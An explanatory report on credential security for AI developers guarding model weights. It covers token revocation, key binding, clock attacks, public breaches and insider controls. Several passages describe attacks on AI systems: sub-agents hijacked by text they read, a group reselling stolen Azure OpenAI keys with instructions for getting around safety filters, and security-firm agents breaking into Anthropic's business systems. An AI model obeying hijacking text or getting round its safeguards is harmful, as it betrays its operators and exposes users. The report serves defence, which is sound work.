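AI agents make misuse more likely because text they read can redirect them. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined four common frameworks for building or connecting agents and found that three provided neither short-lived credentials nor revocation by default. They also simulated a typical set-up, in which a main agent passes its own bearer token to every sub-agent. A hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions in the synthetic environment. When a separate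 service issued each sub-agent a narrower, short-lived token, a hijacked sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions.

Both figures follow largely from how the researchers built the simulation, and the researchers work for a company that sells such controls. The reasoning is still sound. A short lifetime doesn't replace narrow permissions, because a hijacked agent can do a lot of damage in five minutes if its token permits everything.

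### Withdrawing a credential early

In the oldest revocation method, the issuer publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates, and services download it every few hours or days. A service continues to accept a revoked certificate until it downloads the updated list. For tokens, Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest considering a similar method called Token Status List, which gives each token a position in a string of bits. With one bit per token, a list covering a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression.

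A service can check whether a credential is still valid by asking the issuer each time someone presents it. This adds a network request to every use and shows the issuer who is using which service. Microsoft decided that such checks would be too expensive for Entra ID, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a report of tests by the security firm ERNW.

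The service also needs a rule for when the issuer doesn't respond to a status query. Browsers have traditionally accepted the certificate in that case, which is called failing open. But an attacker who has a stolen certificate and can intercept a victim's connection can usually block the query too, so the browser accepts the stolen certificate. Failing closed means refusing the credential when the issuer doesn't respond. This stops the attacker, but it also locks out legitimate users during an outage at the issuer.

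The stricter rule makes sense for the service that releases decryption keys for weights, because a delay does less harm than a copied model. A public API might instead accept a status answer up to five minutes old, which adds up to five minutes to *P*.

With a pushed blocklist, a software maker sends its users a list of keys or certificates to refuse, so their software doesn't have to query whether each one has been revoked. Chrome did this with eMudhra's keys, but programs such as curl received no such list. A service that receives no update can't tell whether there is nothing new to revoke or the connection has failed. If signed messages were sent on a regular schedule, even when nothing had changed, a missing message would reveal the failure.

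Continuous access evaluation, or CAE, applies the same idea to logins. If an administrator disables an account, Entra ID sends an event to participating services. When someone next presents a token for that account, the service finds the event, rejects the token and signals the program to get a new one. Entra ID then requires a new login. Microsoft warns that this process can be delayed by up to 15 minutes, but a service can enforce network location rules immediately because it can check the address of each request.

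ERNW's measurements were mostly within that limit. SharePoint and Teams usually refused a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. ERNW measured each combination of service and event only three times, so the figures are rough.

Coverage was a bigger problem than speed. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found signs of CAE support in only 33 (about 4.5 percent). It found none for Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, where a developer might keep encrypted weights and their keys. Azure DevOps, which stores and builds code, was among the 33. When Microsoft announced that support, Wong (2025) wrote that access to Azure DevOps could previously continue for up to an hour after an account was disabled.

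The program requesting a token chooses whether to ask for one that CAE covers, so support in the service isn't enough. A thief with an ordinary refresh token can ask for a token that CAE doesn't cover. ERNW also found that Microsoft's own programs often requested tokens without CAE coverage. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) suggests that the likely reason is compatibility with older programs, and argues that Microsoft's programs should now use CAE tokens whenever possible.

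CAE also responds only to certain events, such as a disabled account, a changed password or a high-risk rating from Microsoft. It doesn't respond when someone is removed from a group, and Microsoft says that change can take up to a day to take effect. A developer that controls access to weights through group membership should therefore revoke a researcher's sessions as well as removing her from the group. CAE doesn't support guest accounts, which many companies use for contractors.

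Because CAE tokens can be revoked faster, Microsoft lets them last up to 28 hours. It says this makes applications more stable without weakening security, and that shorter lifetimes made its services less reliable when it tried them and didn't eliminate the risk. That argument holds only for events that CAE covers and someone detects, since a thief who goes undetected gains more than a day of access. Only seven of the 33 services issued the longer tokens. ERNW confirmed that an administrator can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting any rule for how often users must sign in.

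### Tokens that work only with a key

A stolen token is much less useful if the service also requires proof that the sender holds a particular private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define one such method, DPoP, which works as follows:

1. The program generates a key pair, signs its request for a token with the private key, and includes the public key.
2. The issuer verifies the signature and ties the token to that public key, typically by writing a hash of the key into the token.
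3. For each later request, the program signs a new proof covering the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
4. The service verifies the proof, checks that its key matches the token, and refuses proofs that are too old. It can also store the unique numbers to detect repeats.

Mutual TLS gives similar protection within the encrypted connection. The program and the service each present a certificate and prove they hold its private key. The issuer has put a hash of the program's certificate into the token, and the service checks that it matches the certificate the program presents. This suits programs that already have SPIFFE certificates but is awkward for people using browsers.

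Either method stops a thief from using a token found in a log file or stolen from another service. But an attacker who can run code inside the program can still have it sign whatever he needs. Fett and colleagues treat that attack as out of scope. Dantuluri and Sundi confirmed this limit in a test of their own system, where a stolen token worked for an attacker who could also present the victim's workload identity.

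An attacker with brief access to the program can also have it sign proofs dated in the future, then use them later from another computer. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent random number that the service chose. If the service doesn't require this, the proofs still stop working when the tokens that existed at signing expire, because each proof contains the hash of one of those tokens.

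Every DPoP proof contains the program's public key, and the examples in the standard use P-256. If someone could quickly compute a P-256 private key from its public key, one captured proof would let them impersonate the program for as long as they had a valid token. The standard allows other algorithms, so developers can avoid this.

### Copying two terabytes in 27 minutes

Suppose a thief with a valid token downloads a 2-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so the transfer takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the thief stole a one-hour token 10 minutes after it was issued, 50 minutes remain, enough to copy the full checkpoint once.

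Revocation also leaves little time to respond. If a revocation takes 15 minutes to reach the storage service, the security team has to detect the theft and revoke the credential within 11 minutes and 40 seconds of the download starting to keep the thief from getting the complete file. By the time the team revokes it, the thief has about 44 percent of the file.

A limit on outgoing traffic helps more. At 100 megabits a second, the same transfer would take about 44 hours, which would give the security team time to act and require the thief to renew a one-hour token many times. The limit would also slow legitimate transfers of weights, so it is practical only if the weights rarely leave the building. The thief also needs the decryption key to use the download, but he can get that in a single brief request.

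The requirement to renew an expired token takes effect only when the service checks the token, and many services check only at the start of a connection. Amazon's S3 storage service, for example, checks the expiry of a signed download link when the request arrives, so a download that begins a minute before the link expires can continue to the end. Splitting the file into small parts and requiring a valid token for each would reduce how much could be downloaded after expiry.

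The usual SSH server for remote logins checks a user's certificate at login but doesn't close the session when the certificate expires. A researcher who logs in to a training cluster with an eight-hour certificate can therefore keep that session open for a week.

Microsoft documents a milder case in its Office applications, where someone whose access has ended may be able to keep working in a document that several people are editing until they close the document or the application. If the organisation has a rule about network addresses, the limit is one hour, and an administrator can reduce it to 15 minutes or less.

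To make an expiry time apply to the whole session, the service has to close the connection when the credential expires or repeat its checks at intervals. That is difficult for a training job that runs for weeks. The job can renew its own credentials, but its permission then needs a separate end date that automatic renewal can't extend.

### Attacks on the clock

If an attacker turns a service's clock back by a day, tokens that expired in the past day become valid again. Turning it forward far enough makes every current token look expired, locking out legitimate users. In 2015, researchers at Boston University showed that attackers could change the time on computers that used the Network Time Protocol without authentication. Some attacks worked even when the attacker could not intercept the victim's traffic.

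A service can resist this by using authenticated time from several independent sources and raising an alarm if they disagree or the clock jumps. A virtual machine restored from a snapshot may start with the snapshot's time, so it should correct its clock before accepting any credentials. The host can often set a virtual machine's clock too, which matters when the owner has put the machine in a protected environment because they don't trust the host.

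A clock that moves backwards can also defeat protection against token reuse. Baskaran and colleagues propose tokens that expire after five minutes for AI companies that buy access to web content. If the tokens are single-use, the website stores the number of each one it receives and rejects repeats. It can delete each number after five minutes because the token will have expired. If the website's clock then goes back ten minutes, a used token becomes valid again and the website has no record of it.

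If the issuer's clock is a day fast, the issuer will set expiry times a day too late. A service can detect this by checking the issue time recorded in the token and rejecting the token if that time is well in the future. It can't reject every future time, because small differences between clocks are normal. The OpenID Foundation's *Require servers to allow for clock skew* proposes that servers accept differences of seconds or minutes.

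### Outages from expiry and renewal

Short lifetimes mean more renewals, and a missed renewal can stop a service or disable a security check. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British operator O2 for most of a day. At the credit agency Equifax, an expired certificate kept a security device from inspecting encrypted traffic, which helped intruders go undetected for 76 days in 2017. Staff noticed the suspicious traffic soon after they replaced the certificate.

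A company with 10,000 public certificates, each replaced only on its last day, would replace about 9,200 a year under a 398-day limit and 78,000 under a 47-day limit. If one in 1,000 replacements failed unnoticed, about 78 certificates a year would expire while still in use, up from about nine. Automation normally makes failures rarer and renews certificates early enough to try again. But AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes the Taiwanese authority TWCA, which abstained in the vote, as fearing that websites unable to automate might abandon encryption. That would be worse for their users than a long-lived certificate.

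Key rotation can also fail. In March 2021, an automated system at Microsoft removed a signing key that staff had marked to keep. Applications around the world stopped accepting tokens signed with it, and some services took about 14 hours to recover. Rotating keys more often creates more chances for such a fault, though it also gives engineers more practice fixing it.

A shorter lifetime also reduces how long services can keep running when their credential issuer is down. If a program renews its 47-day certificate with a third of its life left, it can tolerate an outage of more than two weeks. A one-hour certificate renewed at the halfway point allows only 30 minutes. In December 2020, a failure in Google's central identity system made Gmail, YouTube and other services that required a login unavailable for about 50 minutes, which is longer than that one-hour certificate would allow. Microsoft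 says that combining longer-lived tokens with revocation can make applications more resilient.

An AI developer with thousands of machines on one training run could lose expensive computing time in an outage of that length. The developer could run several copies of the issuer in separate buildings, but each copy needs a signing key that a thief could steal. It could also give the machines longer-lived certificates that let them continue the current job but not request decryption keys for other checkpoints. The job would then survive an outage of several hours, and a thief who stole one of those certificates could not use it to unlock the developer's other models.

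## Which links broke in real breaches?

Few intrusions have been described publicly in enough detail to show which of these checks failed. The best-documented one hit Microsoft's email service in 2023. The intruders took emails rather than model weights, but they used the same kind of signed token that an AI developer's identity service gives a researcher. OpenAI also builds its own logins on a Microsoft service. Other cases happened at AI companies themselves, but much less about them is public.

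For each breach, it helps to ask which credential the intruders used, how they got it, how long it worked, which check should have stopped them, and what remains unknown.

### Storm-0558 and the 2016 signing key

On 15 June 2023, security analysts at the US State Department noticed unusual access to staff mailboxes, and they contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft at first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or compromised a device, but on 26 June its investigators found that the intruders were using tokens that Microsoft's identity system had never issued. The tokens' signatures were valid because the intruders had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

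A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and considers a Chinese espionage operation got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), for which the board questioned Microsoft, several victims and rival cloud companies.

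Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It rotated consumer keys infrequently and by hand, although rotation for business accounts was automated. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped rotating consumer keys. No system warned staff about the age of the keys still in use, so Microsoft's services still accepted the 2016 key more than two years after its planned retirement.

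The signing key that Storm-0558 acquired should have worked only for consumer mailboxes. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also worked for organisations' mailboxes. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one place. The software library it gave developers could verify a token's signature, but didn't check whether the signing key belonged to the right kind of account. When the mail service switched to the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library did both, so the service never checked the account type.

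Microsoft could have protected the State and Commerce Departments from this key by retiring it on schedule, because it would have stopped working before the mail service acquired this flaw. Without the flaw, Storm-0558 could still have read consumer accounts, but not the departments' mail.

Storm-0558 set up the servers it used on 15 May 2023 and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, but it may have begun earlier, because logs were usually kept for only 30 days. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, then cleared cached data in other systems so that they would stop accepting tokens made with it. The intruders kept trying to use the invalidated key, which helped the investigators. No legitimate system was still signing with it, so every new signature had to be a forgery.

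### How did the key get out?

When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft had still not established how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. Its 46 hypotheses included an attack using a quantum computer and theft by an insider while Microsoft was creating the key.

In September 2023, Microsoft proposed an explanation for how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. According to the company, a consumer signing system crashed in April 2021, and a software fault left the key in the crash dump, a saved snapshot of the program's memory. Staff then moved the dump to a debugging system on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable route.

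Microsoft corrected that account on 12 March 2024. It had never found a crash dump containing the key. The software fault affected whether a dump could leave the secure signing system, not whether it could contain the key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft knew soon after publication that the original post was inaccurate but corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it.

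Microsoft still considers it most likely that staff mistakes let the key leave the signing system and that Storm-0558 found it through an engineer's account. Circumstantial evidence supports this. Microsoft believes the group compromised the engineer's computer at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft bought that company in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials without detecting the compromise. Between April and August 2021, the group captured one of the engineer's login tokens, replayed it to enter Microsoft's network, and looked for documents about identity systems.

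That gives the group a motive and an opportunity, but no evidence directly links the 2021 intrusion to the stolen key. If Storm-0558 took the key by another route, that route may still be open. Nobody knows whether the group took other keys.

Better custody records might have settled the question. The board recommends logging all access to signing keys and keeping the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. For a key created in 2016 and withdrawn in 2023, the earliest logs would have to last about nine years.

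### Why a customer noticed first

The State Department found the intrusion because it paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included a log of every program opening a mailbox. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual entries. The rule had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated this alert anyway.

Few other victims had that log. The Commerce Department asked Microsoft for records of past activity, but Microsoft hadn't collected the premium log because the department didn't have the licence. Microsoft first told the department that the theft took place on 21 June, but later logs showed that the intruders first got access on 6 June. In Britain, investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice suggested that someone was stealing tokens from the devices.

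Microsoft could have detected the forgeries itself by keeping a database of the tokens it issued. A service receiving a token would look up its identifier and refuse any token that wasn't in the database. A thief with the signing key could produce a valid signature but couldn't add an entry to the database. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that after an earlier attack, which Google has linked to the same group, Google rebuilt its identity system to rely as far as possible on tokens checked this way.

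The board notes that this lookup can't cover outside services that rely on a cloud company's login. An AI developer could still use it for the low-traffic service that releases decryption keys for model weights. Different people would need to administer the database and the signing key, or one intruder might be able to forge both the token and its database entry.

### Stolen API keys and resold access

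A stolen API key usually exposes only one customer's account, but many people hold API keys, and they leave them in many places. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using its customers' keys to generate images through Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. It sued ten unnamed people that December, and in February 2025 it named four of them, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

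According to Microsoft, the group collected credentials that customers had exposed publicly. It built software that forwarded buyers' requests using the stolen keys and sold access with instructions for getting around the safety filters. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft conceded in its original complaint that it didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys.

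The service's check worked as designed, since each key was genuine and had not been revoked. But the keys worked from any machine. If the customers had allowed requests only from their own network addresses, or had replaced the keys with short-lived tokens, a key copied from a public file would have been little use. A spending limit would have reduced the damage. The security firm Sysdig, which named this kind of theft "LLMjacking", estimated in 2024 that it could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

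How long a leaked key stays useful depends mostly on when somebody notices it. In 2019, researchers at North Carolina State University monitored public code on GitHub and found that 81 percent of the secrets they detected were still visible 16 days later, though that figure doesn't show how many still worked. The security company GitGuardian, which has tested whether leaked secrets work, reported in 2024 that more than 90 percent were still valid five days after it had warned the person responsible. In 2025 it reported that 70 percent of the valid secrets it had found in 2022 still worked.

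GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, and its figures cover every kind of service. Leaked AI keys may be disabled sooner than average, because GitHub scans public code and reports the keys it recognises to companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, which can disable them automatically. This can cut exposure from years to minutes, but it doesn't help with a key in a private chat, a shared document or a code site that nobody scans.

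Leaks by an AI developer's own staff can be more serious. In 2025 an employee of xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, left an API key in public code on GitHub. GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted the company's security team. The key gave access to unreleased models and to private ones built for SpaceX. A one-week expiry would have ended the exposure even if nobody had read the warning. Public accounts don't establish whether a stranger used the key while it was exposed.

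Stolen keys also supply a market in cheap model access. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* describes Chinese resellers, known as "transfer stations", that offer Anthropic's models for as little as 10 percent of the official price. Customers send requests to the reseller's server, which forwards them through accounts the reseller controls. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* attributes the low prices to stolen credentials, cheaper models passed off as Claude, and the sale of customers' prompts and answers as training data.

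### A restricted model reached through a contractor

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a limited number of companies. Salesforce Ben's *Claude Mythos Security Breach* cites a Bloomberg source who said a small group from a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the plan. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg reported the case later that month, and the source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

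One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group located the model using that person's credentials and details from a data breach at the AI training company Mercor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

The group needed the Mercor details to find the model's address, so keeping the address private may have slowed the group slightly. But an address isn't a credential, and it can leak through any company that handles it. Accepting the contractor's credentials only from the contractor's managed computers would have made them harder to share. If the worker took part willingly, however, the group could have sent its requests through the worker's computer. In that case, limiting the worker's access to the models they were evaluating would have been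 a better defence.

The source said the group hadn't used Mythos for cybersecurity. Anthropic could check that against its request records, but the public has only the source's word.

### Cathedral's route into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for security flaws.

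Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents exploited third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Neither company has named the software suppliers or the flaws, and the type of credential involved is not public.

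Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. This is Anthropic's own finding, but nothing reported from Cathedral's draft contradicts it.

Cathedral called the test a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Cathedral said it had minimised its access to data.

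Some of the dispute concerns what the 12 hours measured. An Anthropic spokesperson said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report. The 12-hour figure and the spokesperson's account can both be true if Cathedral started counting when its agents turned to the outside software. In that case, the test suggests Anthropic's own defences were considerably stronger than those of its suppliers.

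Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their fixes. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s request. According to 凤凰网, he thought the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though many companies struggle with the same risk.

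Business software often holds a long-lasting token for a company's email, files or chat so that it can work without anyone logging in. An intruder who breaks into the software can use that token, and the company's hardware security keys don't help because no employee is logging in. A developer can limit the damage by giving each supplier's token as little access as possible and by keeping the systems that hold weights from accepting such tokens. Anthropic says that separation held. But an intruder who could read staff messages and meeting notes might learn who approves access to weights, which would help in planning the next attempt.

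### Accounts opened under false identities

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of training their models on answers from American models without permission. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 by sending millions of requests.

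Much of this access came through accounts and keys that American developers and cloud companies issued in the normal way to customers who misrepresented who or where they were, so no credential had to be stolen. The failure was in identity proofing, which happens before the first login. Every later check can work correctly and still allow access, because the key belongs to an account in good standing.

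Lawfare describes businesses that help Chinese customers pass the identity checks. They supply foreign phone numbers for text-message codes, arrange payment and generate fake identity documents. If the fakes fail, agents travel to poor countries and recruit real people to complete the verification in person. A stricter document check would not stop this, because the person and the documents are genuine, but someone else then uses the account.

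Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach. An AI developer looking at one account at a time might see nothing unusual.

The agencies therefore recommend looking for patterns, such as new accounts that immediately run at their maximum allowance, and comparing records between AI developers, cloud companies and resellers. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful for training. Honest customers flagged by mistake may then get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

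Revocation cuts off these accounts within minutes, but it is less effective than it would be against a single thief. The agencies describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks one.

The evidence that these accounts existed is stronger than the evidence about who was behind all of them. ChinaTalk argues that American reports misread the reseller market, which mostly serves ordinary Chinese developers who can't buy access directly. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may only have misdated the copying, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's finer details.

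China rejects the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called a similar claim in an April White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the memo's author, White House adviser Michael Kratsios, also argued that the abilities of models built this way may not last.

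### What the cases have in common

| Case | Credential | How the users got it | Check that could have stopped it | How long it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Forged tokens | Stolen signing key; route unknown | Key retirement; issuer check | At least six weeks |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Customers' API keys | Public exposure, at least in part | Network restriction or short expiry | Not public |
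| xAI key, 2025 | Employee's API key | Left in public code | Expiry; response to the warning | At least 59 days |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Contractor's login | Through a forum member | Device restriction; narrower permission | From announcement day until at least Bloomberg's report |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Not public | Flaws in suppliers' software | Limits on suppliers' access | Anthropic cut access the day it flagged the activity |
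| Distillation, 2024–26 | Properly issued accounts | False identities | Identity proofing; comparison across accounts | Varied by account |

None of the published accounts describes anyone breaking a signature scheme or guessing a private key. Attackers could have guessed eMudhra's weak private keys, but nobody has reported an attack that used them. Where the credential is known, it either was genuine or carried a genuine signature. Most of the missing controls were simple, such as an expiry date or a check on which issuer had signed a token, and the companies involved already knew how to build them.

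These cases can't show how often each link fails, because nobody knows how many keys and accounts were at risk or how many thefts went unnoticed. Known cases also overrepresent thefts that are easy to detect. Suppose investigators detect half of 10 noisy thefts and 2 percent of 100 quiet ones. The public would hear of five noisy thefts and two quiet ones, although the quiet ones were ten times as common. Storm-0558 might have gone undetected if the State Department had bought a cheaper licence.

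These cases also provide little evidence about weight theft, because none of the intruders is known to have taken any weights. In the two weight leaks that RAND cites, the files appear to have come from people who had received them legitimately. A copy of Meta's model appeared on a public forum in 2023 after Meta had sent the model to approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

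## Can the chain stop an insider who holds valid credentials?

The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights both appear to have started with people who were allowed to have the files. Authentication can't prevent such leaks, because a researcher who steals a checkpoint is authorised to access it. Her hardware key signs the challenge, her token carries the right permission, the approved machine passes attestation, and the log correctly records her name.

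A developer can still limit what an insider can do with one valid credential. The developer can give access to fewer people and only for particular tasks, require a second person's approval, monitor how people use their access, and restrict how fast data can leave the building. Governments and banks developed most of these methods long before AI developers needed to protect model weights.

### Linwei Ding's year of uploads

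Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential files about the company's AI data centres. According to the 2024 federal indictment, he copied text from those files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads began in May 2022 and continued for about a year.

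The Justice Department later put the total at more than 2,000 pages, covering Google's AI chips, the hardware that connects them, and the software that coordinates thousands of them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, none of which involved model weights.

Google learned of the earlier uploads only after Ding had resigned. In December 2023 it noticed that he had uploaded more files while in China, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted them. Later that month the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as chief executive of his own AI start-up. Its staff then searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. They also found video of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was abroad. The badge worked like a bearer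 token, so the door system recorded Ding as present.

Every login in this case was genuine. Blocking uploads from work computers to personal accounts would have stopped the method he used, though he could have photographed his screen instead. Narrower access would have limited what he could copy by any method.

### Who needs access?

Some OpenAI staff have worried for years about how much their colleagues could see. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's density may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

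OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository doesn't contain model weights. The two accounts are compatible. Ding's case shows that technical details are valuable even without the weights.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he had also used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. 凤凰网 reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) quotes researchers who called for tighter controls on what employees can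 access. Such controls could limit an employee's internal search results to what they need, though they wouldn't stop a hidden recorder.

The preliminary SL5 standard sorts every job at a developer into five sensitivity levels by its access to the most sensitive models and critical systems. Thiergart and colleagues describe these levels as the closest private equivalent to government security clearances.

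| Level | Examples of what the draft adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form, confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and references; notice of travel |
| SenL-5, for custodians of weights | Intensive monitoring of sensitive systems; restrictions after leaving the company |

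Rescreening ranges from every 18 months at the lowest level to every 13 months at the highest. But a company can use only records that private employers may lawfully obtain, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that is enough against a foreign intelligence service. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts or new laws that let the government help with vetting.

Granting access per task reduces exposure further. If 50 people each need the weights for four hours a week, permanent access leaves all 50 accounts usable for all 168 hours of the week. With four-hour grants, a thief who takes over one account at a random moment has a 2.4 percent chance of finding it active. The grants hinder an insider less because she can wait for her own four hours, but she must give a reason that someone else can check. RAND would end permanent access at SL3. Anthropic's *Improving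 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing weights.

### The arithmetic of dual authorization

Dual authorization requires two authorized people to approve an action. In the SL5 draft, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian if the action involves weights. A related rule, two-person integrity, requires two authorized people to be present in protected areas at all times. Only SenL-5 staff may enter these areas without an escort.

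The benefit depends on how many people have access. Suppose each of *n* people is corrupt with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

With 50 people and *p* = 1 percent, the chance that nobody is corrupt is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent. The chance that exactly one is corrupt is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 30.6 percent. That leaves 8.9 percent for two or more. The table includes a group of 20, which is RAND's SL3 limit on the number of people able to copy weights.

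| Authorised people | At least one corrupt | At least two | At least three |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Cutting the group from 50 to 10 makes at least one corrupt member about four times less likely, but a corrupt pair about 21 times less likely. Better vetting has a similar effect. Halving *p* to 0.5 percent cuts the chance of a corrupt pair among ten people to 0.11 percent, about a quarter of the previous figure.

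Nobody has measured *p* at an AI developer, so these figures only compare arrangements. They also aren't probabilities of theft, because two corrupt employees would still have to find each other and agree on a plan.

An insider is also less likely to get a corrupt second approver if the system assigns one at random. In a group of 50, a corrupt requester who can pick any colleague succeeds if at least one of the other 49 is corrupt, which has a probability of 39 percent. With random assignment, the probability is 1 percent, and an honest approver might report an odd request. NIST's guidance, which the SL5 draft adopts, suggests rotating approval duty to make collusion harder.

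The approval has to cover the exact action. If an approver agrees to "checkpoint access for debugging", the requester can debug one checkpoint and copy another. A safer request names the checkpoint's hash, the destination machine, the operation and the end time, and the approver signs all four.

Thiergart and colleagues allow two ways of enforcing the rule. An approval program can count signatures, but anyone who can change the program can remove the rule. Alternatively, the decryption key can be split among the approvers, with the kind of secret sharing used for root keys. This prevents the rule from being removed that way, but slows every routine access.

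### When one cause compromises both approvers

The small numbers in the table assume that approvers fail independently, and that independence is easy to lose. An intelligence service that threatens one employee's relatives abroad can look for a second employee with relatives in the same country. A phishing message that fools one member of a team may fool another. A malicious update to the team's laptops could take over every approver's session at once. A manager can also press two subordinates to approve something quickly.

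If there is a 2 percent chance of an event that compromises the whole group, the probability that at least two of ten people are compromised rises from 0.4 percent to 2.4 percent. The shared event accounts for 2 percentage points of that total, so reducing the group from ten to five would barely change the result. The developer would reduce the risk more by choosing approvers from different teams and countries, who have different managers and whose computers are administered separately.

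Habit also makes approvers less independent. In a group of ten custodians who approve each other's requests every day, the second approver may stop reading them. The developer can test for this by occasionally submitting a harmless request that breaks the rules and seeing who approves it.

### People who can issue credentials to themselves

An administrator of the identity service may not need an accomplice. If she can register a new security key to a colleague's account, she can request the weights under her own name and approve the request under his. The records will show valid signatures from two people and no error.

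| What the administrator could do | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Add a security key to an approver's account | Require two administrators, alert the account's owner, and bar new keys from approving weight access for several days |
| Add herself to the group with access | Have the key service for the weights keep its own list of people, run by another team |
| Create an account for an invented employee | Match accounts to staff records that she can't edit |
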